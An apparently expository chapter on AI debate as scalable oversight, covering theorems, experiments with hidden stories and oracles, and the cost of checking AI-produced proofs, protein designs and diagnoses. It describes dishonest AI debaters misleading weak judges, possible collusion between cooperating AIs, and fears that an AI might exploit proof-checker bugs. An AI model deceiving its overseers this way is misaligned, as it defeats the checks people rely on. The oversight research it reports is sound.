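Let $\varepsilon$ be the margin the judge is willing to overlook, so that the chosen model makes at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the better one. For a failure probability of $\beta$, the protocol samples

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{4(2+\varepsilon)}$$

pairs. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\beta=1\%$, this is about 660, and it does not depend on how rare the disagreements are. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 32,500. The judge can leave the runs of the models to Alice and Bob as well, so that a single query, to either a model or the laboratory, settles everything. When some errors are worse than others, as with a predicted distance, the guarantee weakens to a factor of slightly more than three.

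According to Canetti and colleagues, a judge with a single prover would have to run the experiment on almost all of the trillion pairs to get a comparable guarantee. If Alice leaves out the disagreements that make her favourite model look bad, there is no second prover to point to the half with the false count.

In the basic protocol, Alice and Bob have no access to the laboratory, and the judge does all 660 experiments. The judge does just one only if Alice and Bob can do the experiments themselves, and the honest one then has to do all 660. The proof also assumes that an experiment gives the same result every time. If Alice and Bob could honestly get different results for the same pair, the judge might discard the honest one after the first disagreement.

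Believing one prover for the rest of the protocol is safe only if the other is the one lying. If both lie, Alice could be right about the first disputed pair and then invent the remaining results. Canetti and colleagues suggest adding a final query in which Bob points to a result that Alice got wrong. They expect protocols like theirs to work with provers who are merely rivals, and note that a related protocol for checking computations is used commercially, where provers are paid for telling the truth.

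The judge must also be able to choose the experiment. Suppose two models differ on one input in a million and one of them is perfect. A liar can claim that the imperfect one is perfect, and a judge who sees only random labelled examples cannot refute this until an input on which the models differ turns up, which takes about a million examples on average. Canetti and colleagues prove that a judge who wants an error of at most $\eta$ needs at least $1/\eta$ examples in this situation. The same bound applies to a judge who can choose experiments but can learn how common each input is only from the examples.

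Their remaining lower bound concerns the provers. Suppose two models each output "no" on every input except one, the exception is different for each model, and one of the models is exactly right. Anyone who can only try inputs must find one of the two exceptions to learn which model is right, and this takes on the order of $2^d$ attempts for inputs of $d$ bits. That may be feasible for $d = 40$, which requires about a trillion attempts, but not for $d = 100$.

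Reading the models' code does not, in general, make their disagreements easy to find. Canetti and colleagues show that a protocol with polynomial-time provers could be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP. The provers can find disagreements quickly for some simple models, such as those that each depend on only about $\log d$ known bits of the input.

Refereed learning addresses part of Barnes's worry, since the judge can pick the better model without understanding either. But the verdict covers only the inputs the judge specified. If these were all photographs of dogs on snow, the wolf-like description and the rule about white pixels would score equally. The protocol also only compares the two models with each other, so the better one may still be poor.

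### Learning what the judge accepts

Debaters may also have to learn about the judge. Lechner and colleagues suspect that an AI's main advantage is the facts it has learned, and they object that earlier theory assumes debaters know the judge's standard from the start. In their model, the debaters Alice and Bob know only that the real judge is on a list of possible judges. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, they argue, and they see the verdict. They never see the correct answer, which is the one that a perfect Alice could defend before the real judge. A round counts as a mistake if Alice proposes any other answer.

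The debaters can thus learn about the world only through the judge's verdicts. If the judge's standard is based on a false belief about a drug, debaters who learn to affirm that belief make no mistakes by this definition.

Training usually penalises each debater for every loss. Lechner and colleagues show that a guarantee about worst-case losses can be useless for Bob. If Alice always has the right answer and the best argument for it, Bob loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies have the same worst case, including always agreeing with Alice.

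One example has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the correct answer. If Alice uses the other, weaker argument, the judge sides with whatever Bob says. Alice starts with both the wrong answer and the weaker argument with probability one quarter. If Bob always agrees, she then wins and has no reason to change. Over 1,000 rounds, this leads to at least 250 mistakes on average. The remedy is to count only Bob's losses in rounds that he could have won, a quantity known as his regret. A Bob who minimises his regret can object every time, and the average falls to at most 1.5 mistakes.

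Lechner and colleagues compare opposition with cooperation, in which both debaters try to reduce the number of mistakes and Bob raises objections only for the sake of argument. In their example, the judge gives the correct verdict on one special question regardless of the arguments. On every other question the correct answer is "no", but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will hold up against Bob, so she can't guarantee losing fewer than half of those rounds. If she answers the special question by tossing a coin, she also loses half the time. She therefore counts as optimal in the worst case, even though she is wrong in half of all rounds if the special question keeps coming up. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they remember the first verdict.

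This example is weaker evidence for cooperation than it may seem, because a competitive Alice could also remember the verdict and would do at least as well by the same standard. It shows that a strategy can have optimal worst-case regret and still be foolish, but it doesn't show that competition forces Alice to use such a strategy. It also doesn't test whether two cooperating AI systems might agree to mislead the judge, since both debaters in the cooperative model want the correct answer.

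Their results on wrong verdicts are more worrying. Suppose the correct answer is the same for every question, and the judge reaches it for three of the four possible combinations of arguments. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. Now let the judge slip in a random third of the rounds and give the wrong verdict whatever they argue. The chance of a correct verdict is then

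$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{1}{2},$$

so the verdicts contain no information. In 300 rounds with about 100 slips, the debaters make 150 mistakes on average.

Lechner and colleagues measure the difficulty of a learning problem by $d$, the largest number of mistakes that a hostile choice of questions can force on the best cooperating debaters. This definition assumes that the debaters make no random choices and that every verdict follows the judge's standard. Lechner and colleagues prove that if up to $k$ verdicts are wrong, some problems force on the order of $dk$ mistakes.

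A small example shows where the product comes from. Suppose there is one question and 40 possible arguments. If the answer is "yes", exactly one argument convinces the judge, and if it is "no", none does. Each debate tries two arguments, so 20 debates try them all. Debaters who alternate between "yes" and "no" during those debates make 10 mistakes. If the judge might wrongly dismiss the convincing argument five times, the debaters have to try every argument six times, which takes 120 debates and leads to 60 mistakes.

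In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, $k$ wrong labels lead to about $k$ mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the long-run error rate approaches 1%. Debaters who learn from verdicts, however, may never get close to the judge's error rate.

A matching upper bound limits the mistakes to $16kd$ on average. The debaters run $4k$ copies of the best learning method and propose the answer that most copies give. In each round, one copy chosen at random picks the arguments, and only that copy learns from the verdict. A wrong verdict can therefore corrupt only one copy, so most copies never learn from one. But the constant is so large that, with $d=10$, the bound guarantees fewer mistakes than tossing a coin only if fewer than 1 verdict in 320 is wrong.

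## Experiments with judges who lack the facts

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge follows the rules. Experiments are needed to test whether people and AI models behave this way. In 2018, AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, which made it hard to test how a person would judge a more capable AI. Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by showing the debaters something that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they may pass on.

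Most later experiments follow the same plan. The researchers hide a source, such as a picture or a story, from the judge and let the debaters reveal small pieces of it that they cannot forge. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the judge finds it. The hidden source was only a stand-in for better reasoning, but these experiments also directly test what debate does for a judge who lacks facts.

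### Hiding a picture

In the debates about handwritten digits, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four revealed pixels, close to the 88.9% it reached with six. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could check the judge's response to each, so they played almost perfectly. The liar could try all nine wrong digits, and an image counted as a win for the honest debater only if all nine failed.

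When the liar did not have to name a digit at the start, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

In most of the remaining errors, the judge took the image for an 8 or a 9. To show that a 5 is not an 8, an honest debater would have had to reveal an empty spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit.

### Hiding a story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people play all the roles in debates about science fiction stories, which averaged 27,700 characters. The questions came from a reading test called QuALITY, and most readers given only 45 seconds with the story had got them wrong. The judge saw a question, the correct answer and a tempting wrong answer, but not the story. Each debater defended one answer in turns of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters could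 be quotations, which were highlighted so that the judge knew they were word for word.

The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They also needed less evidence in debates, which revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent does not refute it, so the debater need not support it with a quotation. The players who described a photograph of a cat or a dog relied on the same effect when they left a pixel unrevealed.

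The judges' scores give a less flattering picture. After each round, the judge could stop or pay a small penalty to continue. The final score was

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said "50%" and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Listening to a debate was therefore slightly better than not listening at all, and questioning a consultant was worse, partly because judges were often too sure of wrong answers.

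When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did. It was also worse at deceiving the judge. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies.

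| Debaters | Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed roughly 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that could read all of it.

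Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Better arguments helped both sides of a debate but helped the honest side more. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, and AI judges did worse when a model could ask questions during the debate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to win debates against copies of itself, rather than just choosing the best of several arguments. The debates were about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training rewarded only winning and never used the correct answers. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training.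 Consultants trained in a similar way quoted less, repeated themselves more and did not make the judge more accurate.

Their comparisons also help explain why debate works in these experiments. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read speeches for both answers side by side, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% in a real debate, where each side could respond to the other. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers rather than from refutation. The theorems, by contrast, depend entirely on Bob finding the false step in Alice's argument. The hidden-story experiments support the idea that competing debaters supply useful evidence, but they only weakly support the mechanism in the proofs.

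### Verified quotations

The tool that checks quotations is a small oracle. Given a string of words, it returns 1 if those words occur in the story and 0 if they do not. It answers almost instantly, always gives the same answer to the same query, and leaves nothing to interpretation. In the comparison of who can query the world, this is the case where only the debaters can read the source but they cannot forge what they show the judge.

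Without such a tool, the proof about the hidden coin applies. Khan and colleagues note that a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct.

Khan and colleagues ran debates in three ways to test how much the quotation tool mattered. AI judges were least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and verified quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. The debaters' own prose made the wrong answer easier to defend. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because judging a question from unexplained quotations is unnatural for people.

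Verifying a quotation confirms only that the words are in the text, and a liar can often find real quotations that support a false answer. Arnesen and colleagues reproduce a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater says that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having "all the babies we want". The other says that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on who made a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but at most one answer can be right, so the judge still has to decide what the quotations show about the family's reasons.

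A quotation also cannot show that something is absent, for example that the story never mentions a religious motive. The judge has to rely on the opponent to produce a counterexample if one exists, as with a record missing from a database.

The tool also works only if the judge pays attention to it. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

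### Missing facts and missing skill

Experiments with hidden stories test only one kind of gap between judge and debater. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares this gap with others across nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models of varying ability as judges. In three sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. In the others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

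Debate was better than consultancy on every kind of task, but beating a judge who answers alone is harder. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. On tasks without a hidden article, debate made little difference. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

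Debate thus seems to be better at passing on facts than at making up for weaker reasoning. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a hard science question may depend on a fact that the debaters learned in training and the judge did not. The judge then lacks a fact even though the researchers hid nothing, and the debaters have no article to prove it with. Some of the disappointing results may therefore come from missing evidence rather than a lack of skill.

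Even on the tasks with hidden articles, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model does best with direct access to the information. If it is practical for a judge to read the source, these results give no reason to use a debate instead. Debate is useful when the source is too long to examine in full or when doing so would take too many resources.

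Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A lone consultant that chose the wrong answer usually convinced the judge. When another debater opposed that answer, the judge was much more likely to notice the mistake. But the judge also rejected correct answers somewhat more often when a debater opposed them.

### Yes-or-no questions about a fictional world

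In all these experiments, the debaters decide which parts of the source the judge sees. A judge of a scientific claim might instead want to choose a measurement. One experiment comes closer to this by letting the judge ask an oracle a limited number of questions.

The experimenter had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, with their states, histories and political disputes. The model also wrote 106 questions, each of which required combining several facts and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a trading state compared with its rival. The correct answer is that it strengthened the state, which learned to smelt its own iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that it weakened the state by cutting off its tin and forcing it to develop an inferior substitute.

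Each debate went as follows:

1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the description. One had to defend the correct answer and the other the wrong one.
2. Each made three statements.
3. The judge, which had not seen the description, read the debate. It was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters.
4. The judge could pick a factual statement from the debate and ask whether the description supported it. A further copy of the large model, acting as the oracle, read the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".
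5. After using its allowance of questions, the judge chose a winner.

The experimenter ran three debates on each question, 318 in total, and gave the judge the same debates with different allowances. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
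| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Access to the oracle made both judges worse, though the effect on the small judge is less certain. With no questions, the large judge was wrong in 6 of the 318 debates. With two, it was wrong in 30, so at least 24 of its correct verdicts became incorrect. The small judge's errors rose from 59 to 83 with two questions, which is probably a real effect, but the smaller increases with one and five questions could be due to chance.

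The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that enough questions solve the problem, because it comes from only 39 debates. If the true error rate had still been 5.3%, the judge would have had about a 12% chance of getting all 39 right.

### Why checking made the judges worse

The experimenter read the debates in which a judge had been right without the oracle and wrong with it, and found two main causes.

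About 60% of the large judge's new errors began when the oracle rejected a true, or roughly true, statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the government paid, but not whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". The judge treated this as a sign that the honest debater was unreliable.

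The small judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its new errors, it asked the oracle about a claim from the dishonest debater that was true but had little to do with the question. The oracle confirmed the claim, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case.

Neither error would have occurred if the judge had used the answers well. An ideal reasoner gives each answer only the weight it deserves, so more information cannot make the reasoner less accurate on average. The large judge was right 98.1% of the time without any questions, or odds of about 52 to 1. Suppose the oracle gives the right answer 95% of the time. A "no" is then 19 times as likely for a false statement as for a true one. Even if the whole case depended on that statement, a judge who started at 52 to 1 should still favour the honest debater by about 2.7 to 1.

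The theorems avoid these errors by leaving little to the judge's discretion. In the pointing method, Bob chooses the step to check and the rules fix what each possible answer means for the verdict, whereas the judge in the fictional worlds chose the question and interpreted the answer. The small judge's mistake is like settling the parity of a million sensors by reading one that both debaters have described correctly. A liar can be truthful about almost every sensor, so that reading doesn't show who is lying. A better version of the experiment might let each debater pick one of the opponent's statements to check, and require both to agree beforehand that the result would decide the debate.

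The large judge's errors have more to do with the oracle, and they show one way debate can fail when some of the oracle's answers are wrong. The experimenter considers the oracle's mistakes more a flaw in the design than a deep problem with debate. But people also make the other mistake, trusting someone who has said something true but irrelevant, so a more capable judge might still make it.

The high accuracy without any questions is also surprising. The judge had neither the description nor verified quotations, so the proof about the hidden coin implies that a skilled liar should have left it guessing. But the proof assumes that the liar is willing and able to invent whatever would help. In a sample debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater conceded that the state ended up producing more iron than it had bronze, and argued only that this was misleading. A bolder liar could have claimed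 that iron production collapsed. The 98% therefore probably reflects how these models lie, and it would be unwise to rely on it with models that lie better. The experimenter also raised the possibility of stronger dishonest strategies but had no computing budget left to test them.

### Judges who can see everything

Two studies from 2026 look at how judges use criticism when the researchers hide nothing from them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. Neither copy had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check every verdict against tests or stored answers.

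They compared this with a judge who heard only the proposer's defence. Their measure gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models they tested, and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. That matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

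In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two that did not, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. This drop in checking was clearest with gpt-oss-20B as the judge. It verified the work itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when there was only a proposer, but in 31% after a full debate, where it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it.

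The judges in the fictional worlds made a similar mistake when they deferred to the oracle. An additional source of information can make a judge worse at using the information it already has. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models. They also found that one criticism was enough, as further rounds of argument left the score essentially unchanged. Refutation similarly added little in the experiments with hidden stories.

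*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares AI judges with people. Its experiments involved 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the subject, and the rest started with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

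Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single consultant it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of about nine points between the groups could easily be chance. The evidence that debate helps comes mainly from how people changed their own answers after reading one. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

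AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the change was not statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, it chose correctly only 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. The instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave good enough reasons, so it may have been following conflicting instructions more than weighing evidence.

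The paper suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. Many of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, so the debate gave them little new information. In the experiments with hidden stories, the judge could not have known the answer and had no reason to prefer either side. This fits the difference that Kenton and colleagues found between tasks with and without a hidden article. Results from fiction may therefore overstate how much debate helps in scientific disputes, where judges often arrive with opinions.

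### How a hidden text differs from an experiment

The hidden-text experiments show that people and AI models can often reach the right answer from a small part of a source, if opposing debaters choose that part and software guarantees it is genuine. Judges in human debates needed the equivalent of about four quotations of the maximum length, whereas a story of 27,700 characters would fill 111.

But all 111 already exist before the debate starts, and both debaters are given a complete copy of the story. This is like starting the million-sensor example after Alice and Bob have read every sensor. The experiments measure how much reading debate saves the judge, but not how much work it would take the debaters to collect the facts. That work is negligible for a story, but for a clinical trial it may be nearly all the work of answering the question.

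A complete text also lets the honest debater search for the best evidence. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, Khan and colleagues most often attributed the error to weak arguments by the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations. A more skilful debater could have won by quoting a better passage from the same text. In a dispute about an untested drug, the decisive evidence may not exist yet, in which case even a skilful debater could not quote it.

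Checking a quotation is also free of noise, so a second check always agrees with the first. Laboratory results are noisy, and an honest debater can fail a single check. Judges in these experiments never had to decide how many times to repeat a measurement, or how much a surprising result should count against the debater who predicted something else. The experiments with fictional worlds came closest, because their oracle was sometimes wrong, and there the large judge gave too much weight to the oracle's single answers.

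Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to use other kinds of evidence, and suggest that debates about physics could rely on experimental data. For measurements already recorded, this could work much like quotation, with software confirming that a number appears in the data, though not that the instrument was accurate. They also point out that a model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite, as with the dog breeds learned from a million photographs. The tool then has no passage to check.

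A closer test would replace the story with a simulated laboratory. The debaters would start with a theory but no results, and each measurement would use up part of a budget and include random error. Researchers could then compare a judge who uses debate with one who uses the same total budget on measurements alone. They could also vary how well the debaters predict results before seeing them, since this largely determines whether debate can reduce the number of experiments needed.

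## What it has cost to check recent AI results by proof, test and trial

Researchers who hide a story from a judge already know the right answer. In 2026, people also had to check AI results that could have been wrong. Checking them took anywhere from a few minutes of computer time to a year of treatment for each of 320 patients.

### A proof that a computer can check in minutes

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, so computation alone can settle it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

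They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Experts had already vetted the wording of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a slightly different one? Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
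4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checking software? Lean's own checker and several independently written ones accepted it.

The fourth test took very little machine time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds to go through the whole proof on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. At about four cents per thread-hour, roughly what cloud companies charge, the runs would cost about 14 cents and $1.50. Checkers that can use only one thread took much longer.

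A person could not have done the same check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version of the claimed proof, which ran past 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 12 years to read it.

Each check uses few resources, not counting the work of building the checker. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people using AI found a series of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, and that some worried an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner spent weeks on one design for a safer checker and abandoned it before creating con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was ready only shortly before Alpöge's announcement. Anyone can now use it on the next proof with almost no extra work.

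### The part that people still have to read

Computers cannot do the first of Buzzard's tests, because only people can say what they meant. In the terms of the debate theorems, the test needs a human-judgment oracle. Buzzard gives an example of a possible mistake, which is to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n\ge3$. That claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

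The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean, given Mathlib's definitions, but the statements of other theorems are much harder to read. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a famously long proof. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, which would take about 93 hours to read at a line a minute. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

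Lean code can also prove less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems (13%) does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that the code always did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" on the paper could easily think so.

A verdict also does not bring understanding. The judge can rely on the Riemann proof without knowing why it works. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright.

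The human effort required is falling, though. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all six accepted it within five hours. A person reading a line a minute could get through this version in about eight months of full-time work.

Readers can find errors quickly even without Lean. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). They were playing Bob's role in the debate game, although nobody had set up a debate.

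### Protein designs that mostly did not bind

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that a GPT-6 model had designed to bind to five targets in the body. In principle, a computer could probably work out whether a protein binds to its target, but nobody can yet do this reliably, and a laboratory test is cheaper.

Specialised biology models supplied the proteins' sequences and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory. The biotechnology company Onava then made and tested 322 of the designs. Even after this screening, only 35 (10.9%) bound, according to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

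The hits were also spread unevenly across targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. A judge who needed only one binder, for any of the targets, would have had about a 90% chance of finding one by testing 20 designs at random. The single TrkA binder would have been much harder to find, taking 33 tests on average if each target had about 64 designs.

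If a test costs $200, the whole set costs $64,400, or $1,840 for each binder. That is a reasonable price for a promising drug candidate, and nobody had to find out in advance which designs would fail. But it is thousands of times the price of running a checker over the Riemann proof, for the answer to a much smaller question.

Changing proteins that already bind succeeded much more often. GPT-6 redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. In a similar test on parts of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigns still bound. A design is therefore much more likely to pass its test if it stays close to something already known to work.

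For comparison, the paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%. The two programs were not tested in the same experiment, so the difference may come partly from the choice of targets or the laboratories' methods. On a computer benchmark, OpenAI's latest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%, but as 凤凰网 points out, experiments have yet to confirm that result. The benchmark measures whether a design has the right shape on a computer, and a design can pass computer screening and still not bind, as the 287 failures in Onava's laboratory show.

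Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. According to oaoage, researchers would still have to test whether the protein binds only to its target, is stable, has the intended biological effect, and is safe.

### A drug trial that money cannot shorten much

Testing a drug in patients takes far longer. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late stage of testing that regulators usually require before they approve a drug (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

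The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界. It will assign them at random to treatment groups, one of which receives a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is in which group. Over 52 weeks, the researchers will measure how fast each patient's forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath) declines.

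A trial needs this many people because patients vary. If it splits them evenly between the drug and a placebo and compares the two averages at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference it has a 90% chance of detecting is

$$\delta=(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{160}}\approx0.36\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rate of decline among patients. As with any noisy query, detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many patients.

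More money could add hospitals to the trial and fill it sooner, but a 52-week result would still take at least 52 weeks. A proof checker can finish faster with more processors, as long as its software can divide up the work. The cost argument treats time as one more finite resource, but a judge who has to decide next month cannot have this trial's result by then, however much money is spent.

The company also cannot replace the trial with more computation, because even a perfect model of the drug and the human body would need details of the patients' condition that no one has measured.

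### Buying tests in a simulated clinic

A doctor rarely has the budget to order every test, so part of the skill of diagnosis is choosing which facts to pay for. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested this skill in physicians and in MAI-DxO, an AI system from Microsoft. Their test, built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, worked as follows:

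1. The physician or AI reads a short description of a patient.
2. At each turn, they can question the patient, order tests or give a final diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the complete case record, reveals only what they ask for.
4. The researchers add up the bill. Each physician visit costs $300, and tests cost what a large American health system charged for them.
5. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

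On its own, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed about 79% of cases correctly, at a cost of about $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO had the same model play a panel of doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and one who watched the costs. It diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, at about $2,400 per case. Physicians working without reference materials diagnosed 20% correctly, at about $3,000 per case.

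The physicians could have bought every fact the AI did, but they didn't know which tests to order or what the results meant. This is a problem for the cost argument, which sets a price on each missing fact but assumes that the judge knows which fact is missing. The price can also vary widely with the same underlying model. The panel of doctors cut o3's costs by about 70% without reducing its accuracy.

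The gatekeeper is closer to an environment oracle than the tool that checked quotations in the hidden-story debates, because the player chooses the query and pays for the answer. But the gatekeeper works from a written record instead of examining a patient. If a player orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper, a language model, makes up a plausible result, since a refusal might reveal that the test was unimportant. The invented result might even hint at the diagnosis in a way that no laboratory result would, because the model has the diagnosis when it writes the result.

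Real patients are harder to diagnose in other ways. A scan may take days to arrange, a biopsy can injure someone, and the disease may get worse while the doctor waits. The journal's cases also all ended with a diagnosis, but many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them. Extra tests can harm these people. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

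### Comparing the costs

| Result | What settles it | Time or cost | Errors |
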